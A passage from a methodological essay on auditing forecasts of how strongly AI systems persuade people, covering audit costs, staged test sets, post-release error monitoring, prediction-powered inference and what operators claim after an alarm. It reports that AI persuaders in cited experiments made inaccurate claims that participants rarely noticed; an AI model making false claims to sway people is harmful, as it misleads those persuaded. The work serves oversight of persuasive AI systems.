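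Personalization makes an audit expensive. The last row treats each combination of ten yes-or-no facts as a separate kind of person, which gives 1,024 kinds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid their crowd-worker persuaders £12 an hour, and at that rate a 20-minute session costs £4. Auditing the average error would then cost about £2,000 in pay, and auditing all 1,024 kinds would cost about £2 million.

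Fitting one line to everybody's forecasts needs far fewer participants, since it doesn't need a separate group for each kind of person. But it can't detect errors that cancel among people with the same forecast. If the predictor forecasts 3 pp for both nurses and teachers, and the true effects are 8 pp for nurses and −2 pp for teachers, the line will fit perfectly even though the effect on nurses exceeds a 5 pp limit.

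Forecasts of behaviour take more participants to check than forecasts of belief, because a person either signs a petition or doesn't, and researchers usually have no baseline measurement to adjust for. If half the participants sign, the standard deviation is 50 pp, and detecting an error of 3 pp takes about 4,400 people per group. For donations, the confidence interval that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 40 pp, so detecting the same error would take about 2,800 people per group. An operator who can afford only a few hundred participants can therefore check forecasts of belief but hardly any forecasts of behaviour.

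### Adding one feature at a time

An audit of a finished system may show that the forecasts are too low without showing which feature is responsible. To find the feature, researchers can use a staged test set, which starts with material like the training data and adds the features of AI persuasion one by one. The topics, the source of participants and the predictor stay the same. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues have run experiments with static messages, conversations, personalization and replies chosen by a reward model, so a design like this is feasible. The figures in the table are invented, including the measured effects, which resemble those in the British experiments.

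| Stage | Forecast (pp) | Measured effect (pp) | Underestimate (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message written by a person | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Message written by AI | 6.3 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Conversation with AI | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
| Personalized conversation | 6.8 | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Personalized and optimized conversation | 8.5 | 12.5 | 4.0 |

The underestimate grows by 2.8 percentage points when the message becomes a conversation and by at most 0.5 points at any other stage, so this predictor fails mainly on conversation. Data on conversations might improve it, but more data on AI-written messages would not help much.

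Comparing two stages takes about as many people per group as comparing one stage with a control, so about 250 per stage would detect a jump of 3 pp. Detecting a jump of 0.43 pp, the average effect of personalization in the British experiments, would take about 12,000 per stage. An audit of ordinary size can therefore rule out a large failure at the personalization stage, but it can't show that the predictor predicts the effect of personalization accurately.

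Adding features in a fixed order can also miss interactions between them. Optimization might have little effect on a generic conversation but a large effect on one that draws on a user's health records. The operator can check this by adding a group with conversations that are optimized but not personalized.

The optimized stage needs at least two versions. In one, the system picks the reply with the highest forecast, and in the other, its developer has trained it on real donations or subscriptions. Both are needed because they tend to push the predictor's error in opposite directions. The audit should also include conversations that the operator's own check has approved, since users will receive only these.

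An operator can run some checks at almost no cost before recruiting anyone. If a predictor forecasts a larger effect for a persuader that only repeats its claim than for one that gives a detailed argument, as two of Moore and colleagues' three simulated targets did, it is unlikely to be useful in a conversation. A predictor should also forecast that a chat about recycling will have almost no effect on political beliefs, and its forecasts should change when the persuader switches sides.

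Failing such a check is a good reason to reject a predictor, but passing is weak evidence in its favour, because a developer can design a predictor to ignore repetition and it may still badly misjudge real arguments. Adding a small human group to the staged test would show whether the right forecast for bare repetition is 0 pp or, say, 2 pp.

### Monitoring the error after release

An audit before release covers the system only as it was at the time. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method for monitoring a model after release. It raises an alarm only when the predictor's error has grown by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes in the inputs do not trigger it.

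The operator first calculates U, an upper bound on the predictor's average error in the old data. As new outcomes arrive, the operator updates L, a lower bound on its average error since release. The alarm goes off when

L > U + tolerance.

Because L is valid at all times at once, the operator can check it after every outcome without raising the chance of a false alarm, as in the running tests that bet on p-values. If U has at most a 2.5 percent chance of failing and L has at most a 2.5 percent chance of ever failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. The method doesn't assume a covariate shift, and it still works if the new data keep drifting or if outcomes arrive late or in batches.

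Suppose a predictor's forecasts of final beliefs missed by 10 pp on average in 1,000 old conversations. With a standard 95 percent bound, U is about 13.9 pp. If the tolerance is 3 pp, the alarm goes off only when L exceeds 16.9 pp, so the average error could rise from 10 to 16 pp without triggering it. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that account for how much the errors vary, which are tighter when the errors are similar in size.

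Errors in predicted beliefs are the wrong quantity for a limit on influence, though. A news story could change everyone's opinion and make those errors larger while the system's effect stayed the same. Monitoring the effect requires a control group for as long as the system is in use. An operator could enrol users in pairs, randomly give one of them the AI conversation and the other the control, and calculate for each pair

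D = (treated user's change) − (control user's change) − forecast.

The average of D is the amount by which the forecasts are too low. Suppose they are 3 pp too low, the tolerance is 1 pp, and answers vary as much as in the 250-person calculation. If the operator checks the data only once, about 220 pairs are enough for the lower bound to pass 1 pp in a typical case. A common bound that allows the operator to check after every pair needs about 600 pairs.

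An average over the whole period since release also reacts slowly to late changes. If the forecasts are accurate for the first 1,000 pairs and 3 pp too low afterwards, the true running average error doesn't pass 1 pp until another 500 pairs have been collected. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time, but an operator could instead start one with every model update. For one later method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay is inversely related to the increase in error, so large failures are detected quickly, while an error just above the tolerance may go undetected for a long time.

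### Correcting many forecasts with a few people

Human outcomes are expensive and forecasts are cheap. Prediction-powered inference combines them by using a small human sample to measure how wrong the forecasts are and then correcting the average of a much larger set. For a randomized experiment, one such estimate is

corrected effect = average of (f₁ − f₀) + [average of (y − f₁) for treated people − average of (y − f₀) for controls].

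Here f₁ and f₀ are a person's predicted beliefs with and without the persuasive conversation, and y is the belief the person reports. The first average covers everyone the operator has forecasts for, and the part in square brackets covers only the people in the experiment.

Suppose the average forecast for 10,000 users is 3.0 pp. In a random sample of 500 of them, the average forecast is 3.2 pp and the measured effect is 6.5 pp. The forecasts are 3.3 pp too low in the sample, so the corrected effect for all 10,000 is 6.3 pp. The method works even with a poor predictor because it measures and removes the average error, but the sample has to represent the larger group. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) says human responses have to remain "the source of validity".

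In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) derive a family of estimates for experiments in which researchers have forecasts for everyone but outcomes for only some. Under stated design conditions, these estimates are unbiased even in small samples, and good forecasts make them more precise. Their software helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and forecasts. The approach extends *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025), which treats human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as additional, potentially informative observations.

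The forecasts probably reduce the required sample only slightly in persuasion studies. If they correlate at r with the variation that initial beliefs don't explain, using them optimally multiplies the required sample by about 1 − r². The sample would fall from 250 people per group to 188 with r = 0.5, and to 240 with r = 0.2. Describing participants barely helped language models predict individual behaviour in Psych-201, so r = 0.2 seems more realistic.

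The same idea can speed up monitoring. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added it to Podkopaev and Ramdas's method. They monitored a small language model that answered test questions. At each step they had one question with a known correct answer and 15 without, and they used another model to guess the missing answers. After harder questions arrived, the error passed the allowed level at step 280. The original method raised an alarm at about step 530 and the new one at about step 500. When GPT-4.1 supplied the missing answers, the alarm came at about step 461, or step 450 if the method also adjusted how much it relied on them. In a separate image test, a monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

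These gains are modest, and Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm. An operator who wanted a 5 percent chance would have to wait longer for an alarm. Nobody has tested the method on persuasion. There, a simulated user would have to supply the missing outcomes, and it would probably be less accurate than GPT-4.1 is on test questions.

An operator can also make better use of human participants by choosing how many to assign to each type of conversation. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to divide a sample between survey questions before collecting any answers. Under the classical rule for estimating an overall average, if health and policy conversations are equally common but the predictor's errors vary twice as much in health, health should get two thirds of the participants.

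Prediction-powered inference works very well for checking a limit on a system's average effect. The corrected 6.3 pp is direct evidence that the system exceeds a 5 pp average limit, regardless of the predictor's accuracy. It provides little information about any single conversation, because adding 3.3 pp to every forecast corrects the average but leaves the ranking and the individual errors as they were. The correction also doesn't make the predictor trustworthy elsewhere. *Validating language models as study participants*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, warns that success on some tasks isn't sufficient evidence that a model will succeed on related ones.

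### Limits of new human data

An audit that tests whether a system is too persuasive has to let it persuade people. Moore and colleagues obtained informed consent, warned participants about contentious content, let them stop at any time and told them afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. That disclosure may not undo false beliefs. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Because participants are unlikely to have noticed the false claims, a debriefing should correct them specifically.

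Some experiments would be unethical even with a debriefing, such as letting a system persuade patients to stop their medication. Forecasts on such topics have to go unchecked, although a limit on influence may matter most there.

The participants are also volunteers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which is some evidence that the lead doesn't depend on an unusual mix of people. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part. Recruiting from a system's own users would bring the audit closer to ordinary use, though those who accept may still differ from those who decline, and people who know they are in a persuasion test may be more guarded.

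Delayed effects are hard to audit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 of their participants months later, but the remaining effect was so small (1.9 pp) that a useful check would need to detect errors of about 1 pp, which takes nine times as many people as detecting errors of 3 pp. Developers also replace models so often that the audited system might be out of use before the results arrive. A specification should therefore state when the effect is to be measured, because an audit done on the same day as the persuasion supports claims only about the effect on that day.

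Even without a delay, results become outdated when the model changes, as they would have between the two versions of GPT-4o that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested. An operator who rents a model from another company may not learn that it has changed. The safest policy is to repeat at least the 500-person audit with every new version and to treat the forecasts as unverified until the audit is complete.

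### Responding to an alarm

Podkopaev and Ramdas present an alarm as a reason to consider retraining or re-evaluating the predictor. An operator who enforces a limit on influence also has to decide what to claim in the meantime, and should do so before the audit, because a bad result will be tempting to explain away afterwards.

If the error is small and similar across topics and stages, a wider margin may be enough. Suppose the limit is 5 pp and the operator has been approving forecasts of up to 3 pp, a margin of 2 pp. An audit with 250 people per group finds that the forecasts are 1 pp too low on average, but given sampling error, the average underestimate could be as large as 2.8 pp. The operator should then widen the margin to 2.8 pp and approve only forecasts of up to 2.2 pp. That margin covers the average conversation of the kind tested, but a guarantee for each conversation would need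 a larger one.

The same approach works badly for large errors. If forecasts are an estimated 3 pp too low, the true underestimate could be as much as 4.8 pp, so the operator could approve only forecasts of up to 0.2 pp. Adding 3 pp to every forecast wouldn't change what the operator could approve, because the size of the correction would still be uncertain. An audit with 2,000 people per group would raise the 0.2 pp threshold to about 1.4 pp.

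If the errors are concentrated in one kind of case, the operator can narrow the guarantee to exclude it. For the hypothetical predictor in the staged test, the operator could keep the guarantee for static messages and withdraw it for conversations. The operator would then have to stop the system from holding persuasive conversations, or make sure users and regulators know that the limit doesn't cover those conversations.

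The operator should make no claim based on the predictor when the slope is near zero, when the errors are large and have no clear pattern, or when nobody can ethically run the experiment. The operator could still measure the system's average effect directly, restrict what the system may say, or keep it away from the topic. A retrained predictor needs a fresh audit with new participants, because it may have learned the earlier participants' answers.
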